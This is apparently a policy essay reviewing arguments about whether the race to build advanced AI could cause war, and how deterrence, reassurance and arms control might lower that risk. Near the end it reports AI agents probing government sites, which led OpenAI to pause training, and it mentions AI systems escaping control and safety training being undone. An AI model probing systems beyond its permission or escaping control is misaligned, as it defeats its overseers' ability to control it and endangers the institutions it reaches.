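Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the AI race could lead China to attack Taiwan. American AI depends on Taiwan now but will depend on it less in the 2030s, so an attack would set American AI back most in the next few years. They call this a "shrinking window of opportunity" for China. The window includes 2027, the year by which Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade, and the years in which American companies forecast AGI. If Chinese leaders came to believe they were falling irrevocably behind, they might see a war as a way to win Taiwan and close the gap in AI.

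Pham and Scholten give the opposite answer. They find in a statistical analysis that trade still deters armed conflict, but that the effect depends on which goods states trade rather than how much. Trade deters when it involves chokepoint goods, which are essential inputs that only one firm or country can supply. Russia could invade Ukraine and sell its oil to other buyers, but China could not replace ASML as a supplier of chipmaking machines.

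The two answers conflict less than they seem to. Pham and Scholten show that China can't gain advanced chipmaking by conquest, but China might still attack to cut off the United States' supply of chips, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue. The chokepoint argument also grows weaker with time. The Dutch government, under American pressure, already keeps ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so a threat to withhold them can't deter much, although China would still lose spare parts and older equipment.

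AI probably adds some risk, mainly by giving China a reason to deny chips to others. How much depends on whether Chinese leaders expect AGI soon, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick admit is debatable. They consider politics the more important factor, and cite China's fragile economy and doubts about its army as reasons for caution. *An invasion of Taiwan is uncomfortably likely*, a forum essay, adds that even a blockade would damage the prosperity that the Communist Party's popularity depends on.

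The effect of the new American factories is especially hard to judge. They will reduce what China gains by attacking, which makes war less likely. But they will also make the loss of Taiwan easier for Americans to bear, and Domino Theory warns that this could tempt China to test whether the United States would still defend the island.

A war might also start before transformative AI arrives, for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes this point and cites a prediction market that put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. But the latest public assessment by American intelligence agencies, quoted in The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, is that China does not currently plan to invade in 2027 and has no fixed timetable.

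### Force against a ban

Some people might fight to build AI if they thought it would be wonderful and somebody was forbidding it. The fullest account of such a war is *The Artilect War* (2005) by Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who spent years trying to build artificial brains. An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is a machine far more intelligent than any human.

De Garis expects humanity to divide into two main camps. The Cosmists want to build artilects, almost as a religious duty, and think stopping at human intelligence would be a cosmic tragedy. The Terrans think artilects might exterminate us and that no benefit could justify the risk. As the machines improve, he expects each side to conclude that the other threatens everything it values, leading to a war late this century that kills billions of people. De Garis counts himself a Cosmist, though with misgivings.

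Even in his story, the best-known one about a war for AI, the Terrans, who want to prevent it, have the most pressing reason to strike first. They have to act before the artilects become too powerful to stop, which is the ordinary logic of preventive war. The Cosmists can mostly get what they want by continuing their work, and they prepare to fight because they expect an attack.

De Garis was early to see that AI could divide people over whether humanity should have a successor, and some of that argument is now public. His other premises are weaker. He bases his predicted death toll on the rising toll of major wars up to the middle of the twentieth century, but there has been no war on the scale of the Second World War since 1945. He also assumes that the disagreement will override people's loyalty to their countries and leave little room for compromise, which hasn't happened yet. *Strong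 Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) describes three "tribes" in the current debate, and the enthusiasts among them, called "groomers", want to develop AI carefully, a position that allows for compromise. The United States and China are both building AI as fast as they can afford to, so Cosmists have no need to overthrow either government.

Enthusiasts who faced a ban would usually have easier options than war. They could lobby against it, work in secret, or move to a country that allowed AI. Force becomes attractive only if the ban is worldwide, effective and likely to last, like the enforced halt that MIRI's researchers want.

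Suppose a government wanted to end such a halt. About 60 million people die each year. If the government believed that AI would prevent half of those deaths, it would attribute 900 million deaths to a thirty-year halt. A war that killed 100 million people and ended the halt would then seem to prevent far more deaths than it caused. But if there was also a 10% chance that AI would kill all 8 billion people, and the halt would have removed that danger, ending it would add 800 million expected deaths. The war's expected toll would then be 900 million, equal to the number of deaths it would prevent.

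A government that wanted to escape a halt on AI would probably not have to start a war. Germany broke the military limits of the Treaty of Versailles in the 1930s, and North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other countries did not fight to stop either of them at the time. The government could similarly expel the inspectors, switch on its chips and leave other countries to decide whether to attack. It would need to strike first only if it was sure they would attack.

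The First Opium War is an ugly precedent for going to war over a ban. Britain fought China from 1839 to 1842 after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. Britain was defending a profitable trade against a much weaker country, which suggests that a war over an AI ban is more likely between a strong AI exporter and a weak country that bans its products than between Cosmists and Terrans. But a superpower would gain very little by forcing its AI on a small market.

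### Would a war speed up AI?

People who think war accelerates technology usually mention the atomic bomb. Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six and a half years later. Probably no government would have paid to develop a bomb so quickly in peacetime.

But the same war delayed the bomb elsewhere. Soviet research on fission largely stopped when Germany invaded in 1941, and started again on a small scale in 1943. The war also sped up computing in some countries and set it back in others. The British government built Colossus to break German codes, and the American army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers. Konrad Zuse finished a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, but an air raid destroyed it in 1943. War sped up research in countries whose laboratories were safe and whose governments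 had money to spend. American AI would not be in that position in a war over Taiwan, because the factories it most depends on would be on the battlefield.

Economists disagree about the Second World War's overall effect on innovation and productivity, even in the United States. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that the places and technologies that received the most government research money during the war produced more patents for decades afterward. Alexander Field, in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), argues that the war made American manufacturing less productive, because factories had to switch to unfamiliar products and cope with shortages. Both could be true, since a government can speed up the research it cares about while slowing down most other things.

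AI has less to gain from mobilisation than the bomb did, because it already gets enormous funding. Five American companies were expected to invest about $600 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Domino Theory. That is roughly 2% of the country's output, whereas the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% in its most expensive year. AI companies are short of chips and electricity, and a war would make chips scarcer.

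A wartime government could still give the leading project everybody else's chips. To see whether this would make up for the loss of Taiwan, suppose as before that the leading American project has a quarter of the country's compute, which normally grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Suppose also that the project needs a hundred times its current compute, that the war limits each year's supply of new chips to a tenth of what the country had expected for the first year, and that normal growth resumes after five years.

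| | Project keeps its quarter | Government gives it everything |
|---|---|---|
| Progress depends only on chips | 4.4 years' delay | 2.9 years' delay |
| Better software also makes each chip go three times as far every year | 1.5 years' delay | 4 months' delay |

The war delays the project in every case, though hardly at all in the last one. A government that already had most of the chips it needed could finish sooner than it would have in peacetime, especially if it also dropped safety testing. But it could pool the chips and drop the testing without a war. The estimates are crude and leave out missiles, conscription and the chance that the other side also attacks the data centres.

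Smaller and more distant wars, by contrast, don't destroy the supply chain. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that such wars are likely to accelerate competition in military AI, since armies test new systems in them and others copy what works. They also think, more tentatively, that wartime pressure could lead armies to use AI before it is safe. This is evidence that war speeds up armies' use of AI, but it is little evidence about the research that leads to transformative AI. Their method also estimates only the direction of each effect, not its size.

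### Why these wars look less likely

Wanting transformative AI sooner is a weaker motive for war than fearing permanent defeat. Suppose transformative AI would permanently triple a country's income, and a war would bring it two years sooner. The country would gain two years of extra income, worth four times its current annual income. But a country that expected a rival's AI to leave it with nothing would lose its whole income every year. By the fifth year, its total loss would exceed the first country's gain, and it would keep growing. The motive to hasten AI becomes as strong only when the delay is also permanent, which is why de Garis's argument depends on a permanent ban.

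A state that wants transformative AI sooner also has better options than war, such as buying or smuggling chips, building factories, or stealing a rival's model. It can also take more risks with its own AI, which could end terribly but doesn't require an invasion. A Lowy Institute commentary describes a race in which each government launches an unfinished and unsafe AGI to keep the other from launching first.

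These arguments seem fairly strong, but they are not findings, and no published study seems to compare wars to hasten AI with wars to deny it. Burdette and Demelash compared preventing a monopoly with preserving one. Kempkey and her co-authors note that research on AI and war has dealt almost entirely with conflict between great powers, so even the simple question of how an ordinary war affects AI has received little attention.

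The evidence about China is the most limited. These accounts of how its leaders might connect chips with an attack on Taiwan rely on one economist's speech, an embassy's post about a satellite, military exercises with several possible purposes, and many inferences by Americans.

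## Measures that lower the incentive to attack

A government tempted to attack a rival's AI project has to weigh what the attack would prevent against what it would cost. In simplified form, it attacks if

s × u × V > c.

Here s is the chance that the attack stops the project. V is the attacker's expected loss if the rival continues the project and uses its new power without restraint, allowing for the chance that the project fails. u is the chance that the rival would use its power that way, despite any promises. c is the attacker's loss from attacking, including the risk of a wider war.

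Suppose V is 100, c is 20, s is 80% and u is 50%. The attack prevents an expected loss of 40 and costs 20, so the government attacks. Halving s, u or V, or doubling c, would remove the incentive. So would cutting s, u and V by a quarter each, which lowers the expected loss that the attack prevents from 40 to about 17. It is encouraging that smaller changes can work together, because no single measure looks strong enough to prevent a war. But several measures improve one of the four quantities and worsen another.

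In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the options into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, "threaten and respond" makes an attack more damaging to the attacker, and "reassure and reward" makes peace look safer or more beneficial. Mueller writes mostly about how the United States could deter China, though he thinks the same options are open to China.

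### Making an attack less likely to succeed

A country can defend its AI projects against attack, hide them, strengthen them, or keep spare capacity elsewhere, including in allied countries. Unlike a threat, these measures don't depend on what the rival believes the country would do later, because the defences already exist.

Mueller sees two main weaknesses. The country bears most of the burden in advance, including slower AI progress, and a government that thinks being first is decisive will be the least willing to slow down. An attacker can also strike the weakest point, so strong protection for data centres may achieve little if the power stations or chip factories are exposed. Private companies own most of America's AI industry, and they may resist spending money on a danger they don't believe in.

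Protection also works badly against attacks that do little harm to the attacker. If the attacker in the example above would lose only 0.5 by launching a deniable cyberattack, the attack is worth trying at a 2% chance of success, because it prevents an expected loss of 1. So protection is better at preventing missile strikes than hacking. The "preempt" half of the approach, destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them, could start the war that the country wanted to avoid.

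Frelinger and Mueller propose a broader strategy based on protection, called AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. Attacks on American AI would be less likely to succeed. The United States would also have less to lose from a Chinese breakthrough, so it would have less reason to attack China.

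The main objection is that protection would be costly and incomplete, as Mueller himself says. The strategy also does little to reduce China's fear of American AI, even though most writers expect China to be the attacker. To feel safe, China would need a rideout strategy of its own, with nuclear forces that could survive whatever American AI made possible. An American government that wanted to avoid a preventive attack would therefore have a reason not to threaten those forces, even if it could. Such restraint has some precedent. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

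### Making an attack more costly

Retaliating in kind may not be enough to deter a state that is losing the AI race. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for a queen. The defender would have to threaten something the attacker valued more than its own AI projects, and the attacker might doubt that the defender would carry out that threat.

Nuclear weapons partly solve this problem, since even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. Crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take a large attack, which would run that risk. But there must be some level of damage below which nobody would consider a nuclear response, and neither side knows in advance what that level is.

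Governments can try to make smaller threats believable, but each method has drawbacks. A precise red line lets the rival do anything short of crossing it. Leaders dislike commitments they can't escape, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. A government could put data centres near cities so that an attack on them would be more likely to escalate, but that would amount to using its own citizens as a deterrent. Automating retaliation would be very believable, but it is probably the worst option because a false alarm could easily set it off.

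Covert attacks are even harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish. If retaliation would do 60 units of damage to the attacker, but the victim has only a 25% chance of identifying it, the threat adds 15 units to the attacker's expected losses. With a 75% chance, it adds 45. Better investigation can therefore triple a threat's deterrent effect without new weapons. It also protects innocent countries from mistaken retaliation, which matters if a company's own AI agents can be mistaken for a foreign intelligence service. Mueller thinks the ability to attribute attacks is desirable in every respect, which he says of few other measures. He adds that an attack small enough to stay hidden may not achieve much.

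### Reducing the expected shift in power

Countries would not have to fear a rival's superintelligence if none of them built it. Katzke and Futerman favour this solution. In their trust dilemma, each side would stop if it were confident enough that the other would too. The table uses invented numbers to compare one country's payoffs in a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
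|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 100 | 100 |
| This country races alone | 70 | 120 |
| Both race | 40 | 40 |
| This country stops alone | 10 | 10 |

In the trust dilemma, a country does better by stopping if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, it does better by racing however much it trusts its rival. The two games differ only in the value of racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman put below that of a joint halt because of the danger of losing control.

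The main objection comes from Root, whose first model of the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other. The game they are actually in depends on what their leaders believe. A president who thinks American companies can control superintelligence will value the prize at 120, and an argument that assumes 70 won't change his mind. Persuading governments of the danger would therefore do more for a joint halt than building trust, at least until they accept that winning could be a disaster. After that, they would still need a way to check that the other side had stopped, as the earlier arguments about inspecting a worldwide ban showed.

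There is a more modest way to reduce the shift, which is for neither country to fall far behind. In February 2026 Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposed a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium with four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States shows restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities.
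- The United States learns as much as it can about AI progress elsewhere, and gets better at detecting misuse, accidents and attacks.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry, and society in general, much more resilient.

The first two parts are meant to increase trust and reduce misunderstanding, the third limits the shift in power, and the fourth makes attacks less likely to succeed. Mazarr offers this as an alternative to deterrence by sabotage. He thinks deterrence by sabotage gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because each side's ability to retaliate kept the peace. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

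Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so AI might transform software years before it transforms biology. If so, no country would gain control over the rest in a single moment. He thinks the greater danger is a series of separate incidents, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen or a system escaping control, and warned that the first might come within months. The break-in at Hugging Face in July looks like an early example.

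However, the strategy works best if progress is gradual, and in that case war is already unlikely. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a country slightly behind might be unable to catch up however much it invested. Mazarr says his strategy would absorb such shocks, but it would have to rely on resilience and promises, and he concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. It is also hard to distinguish a country determined not to fall behind from one that is racing.

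Mueller suggests that the leading country should avoid exaggerating what AGI could do in war. This would lower a rival's estimate of V without anyone giving up any chips. But governments have much less influence over how people imagine AGI than companies that attract investors by promising to transform the world.

### Rewards and deliberate weakness

Mueller's third approach is to make peace more attractive. The United States could let American and Chinese companies develop some AI together, exchange technology, or open its projects to more scrutiny. Even a group of allies that excluded China might reassure Beijing if Beijing expected the allies to restrain Washington. Mueller says rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, because a reward given all at once leaves that side with nothing to lose afterwards.

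The most unusual option is to leave AI projects open to attack on purpose. If China knew it could wreck American data centres later if the United States misbehaved, it would have less need to wreck them now. This conflicts with protecting data centres, because a rival isn't reassured by targets it can't attack. Leaving them easy to attack, however, may tempt a rival to strike in a crisis. The policy would also be hard to carry out, since American AI is spread across many sites and several companies, and few politicians would want to justify it to voters.

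Sharing technology involves a similar tradeoff, because it may make a rival less suspicious but better at cyberattacks. Reputations also change slowly, so a government can't expect one reassuring speech to undo years of talk about winning the AI race. Mueller therefore thinks "reassure and reward" may be more useful with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

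### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Patell and Guest examine how the leading country could reassure its rivals without giving up its lead. They say a state is "trampling" when it uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. "Restraint" is their term for a strategy in which a state shows that it wouldn't do this even if it could. In the condition above, restraint lowers u. They don't assume that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage.

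The first of the two problems they identify is the power shift, a form of the commitment problem. Penalties that look severe now may not matter once the state is far more powerful. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt the United States today, but perhaps not if AI had made its economy many times larger. Other countries' disapproval would also matter less to a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

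The second is the type shift mentioned earlier, in which a government's leaders or aims change after it makes a promise. No government has ever held so much power, so a government's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do with that power.

Political scientists distinguish four ways a state can back up a promise with costs. They differ in when the state incurs the costs and whether keeping the promise reduces them.

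| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to abandon |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to show good faith |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying to maintain a monitoring system for years |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A deposit held by a third party |

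Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of peaceful intent here. An expensive gesture is normally convincing because only a sincere government would make it. But a government that secretly plans to dominate the world has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful one does, so it would spend at least as much. Once made, the gesture would cost the same whether or not the government kept its promise.

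Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalise only a government that breaks its word. But making the penalty large enough is difficult. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it.

### A worked example

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game between a leading state and its rival. The leader is either restrained and gains nothing from trampling, or aggressive and gains G. The rival doesn't know which.

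1. The leader sets up a penalty m that it will suffer if it tramples the rival.
2. The rival sees the penalty and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c and prevents the leader from gaining its advantage.
3. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses V, which is more than c.

An aggressive leader that broke its promise would gain G but lose m to the penalty. If G is 100 and m is 30, it would still gain 70 overall, so the penalty wouldn't stop it. Nor would the penalty help the rival tell an aggressive leader from a restrained one, because an aggressive leader would agree to the same penalty to avoid being attacked. If m is at least 100, even an aggressive leader would gain nothing by breaking its promise, so the rival can safely wait without knowing which kind it faces.

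Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive leader might refuse the penalty, and so reveal itself, if it would rather fight early than hold a decisive advantage it couldn't use. Perhaps it would prefer to fight early because it expected the rival to catch up and threaten it.

They then add the type shift. If there is a chance p that a restrained leader will later trample the rival, waiting costs the rival p × V on average, and it will wait only if

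p ≤ c / V.

If the rival would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by being trampled, it will tolerate up to a 20% chance of being trampled. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a new, aggressive government will come to power. The cumulative chance passes 20% in the fifth year, so the reassurance lasts for roughly one presidential term. If the rival would lose 80 by attacking, it would tolerate a chance of up to 80%. Nuclear weapons therefore make restraint easier, because a rival that expects a terrible war will accept a higher risk of being trampled.

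This last step needs a further assumption. If the penalty was large enough to restrain an aggressive leader, it should also restrain a leader who became aggressive later. But the new government may want dominance more than anyone expected when setting the penalty, or the country may have grown so rich that the penalty no longer deters it.

### Penalties and locks

A deposit, or escrow, might provide a large enough penalty. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it abused its power over others, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips would make a better deposit than money because the United States could keep using them and would never need them back. But a state with a decisive advantage might simply capture the chips, and Congress seems unlikely to agree to the arrangement. Like other forms of deliberate weakness,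 it would also tempt anyone who wanted to attack.

A punishment could instead be automatic, such as a switch that cut the power to important military data centres if the United States launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked a little like this, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a rival might trigger the power switch with fake evidence of an American attack, disabling American defences just before it attacked.

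Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible or nearly so. An American AI might refuse to design first-strike weapons, no matter who asked. Or a weapon might work only under certain conditions, such as a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace. A restriction based on the missile's location would be easier to trust than one based on whether somebody has attacked its owner, because both sides would have reasons to deceive a system that checks for an attack.

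The guarantees on AI systems face more basic problems. Developers can't yet make their systems refuse requests reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training. The rival would have to check every powerful model it knew about and be sure there were no others. A model that kept to its restrictions might still help build a successor that didn't. Even a model that never designed weapons could make scientific discoveries that people then used in them.

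More ordinary measures are weaker but available now. A president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over wars and covert operations, but it would need to word the requirement carefully. One past bill required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That requirement might not apply to a first strike by machines, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

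### Certain and uncertain rivals

A rival that is less sure of the threat needs less reassurance. Suppose a rival is certain that AI can bring a decisive advantage and that the United States is about to get one. With the numbers above, it will wait only if American promises bring its estimate of the chance of trampling below 20%. If it instead gives each of those two claims even odds, and thinks them independent, its expected loss is a quarter as large, and the promises need only bring that estimate below 80%.

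A rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs the promises to last only that long. Patell and Guest think real governments are much more likely to be uncertain than certain, so they consider restraint worth trying. That uncertainty also gives the United States a reason to start early, before a rival makes up its mind.

But some of these measures could make a rival more certain of the threat. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons would suggest that the United States expected to have some. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk but think the benefits probably outweigh it.

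Hendrycks and Khoja reject the whole approach, arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Patell and Guest answer that this overlooks that states could build trust deliberately. Their point is a good one if the rival is uncertain, but weaker if it is sure. A rival may also fear that the United States will lose control of its AI. This objection seems harder to answer, because a promise not to dominate anyone does not address that fear.

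### Why arms control is hard for AI

Arms control would let rivals check some of these promises, but Vaynman and Volpe explain in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues why it suits AI badly. Nuclear technology has a fairly narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can recognise. AI is spread throughout the economy, and the same algorithms can organise deliveries or a swarm of drones. A country can therefore easily disguise military work as civilian, and inspections would expose both military and civilian secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

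One proposal is for governments to make military uses of AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" with common standards, under which military AI might run on distinct hardware, carry a watermark that others could verify, or follow special safety rules. To give companies a commercial reason to join, governments might pay more for approved systems, shut non-members out of valuable markets, and help members with the cost of complying. If it worked, the cartel would make military AI more visible and deception harder, so promises would be easier to believe.

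The main objection is that a label identifies only the systems that carry it, and a government planning a surprise would leave it off. The system that rivals fear most might also be a general one that does AI research in a commercial data centre and could start designing weapons whenever its owner asked. Vaynman and Volpe intend their proposal to cover AGI as well as today's AI, but it seems much better suited to drones.

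### What governments and companies have done

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

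Mueller had recommended a dialogue of this kind a year earlier, to make peace at least slightly more attractive to both countries. The dialogue mainly affects trust, by giving a government a channel to explain an accident like the one at Hugging Face, though the other side would still want evidence. Regular meetings may also help with the type shift, because each one gives the weaker side a new chance to judge what the stronger side wants.

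Some companies want to slow the shift in power itself. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Coordinating the pace could reduce V by giving rivals more time to adapt. But if only American companies slowed down, China would have less to fear and the United States would have more.

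OpenAI also paused the training of its latest models in September, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It did so because it was having trouble controlling its agents, and it intends to resume once it has better safeguards. The pause therefore delays the shift in power without making it smaller, and a burst of progress afterwards could cancel the benefit.

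Slowing down also has opponents. Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Later that month President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither the accord nor Anthropic's evaluators would stop the United States from using AI against China. Both could reduce China's other fear, that an American company will lose control of its AI, but only if Chinese officials learn what the auditors find and believe it.
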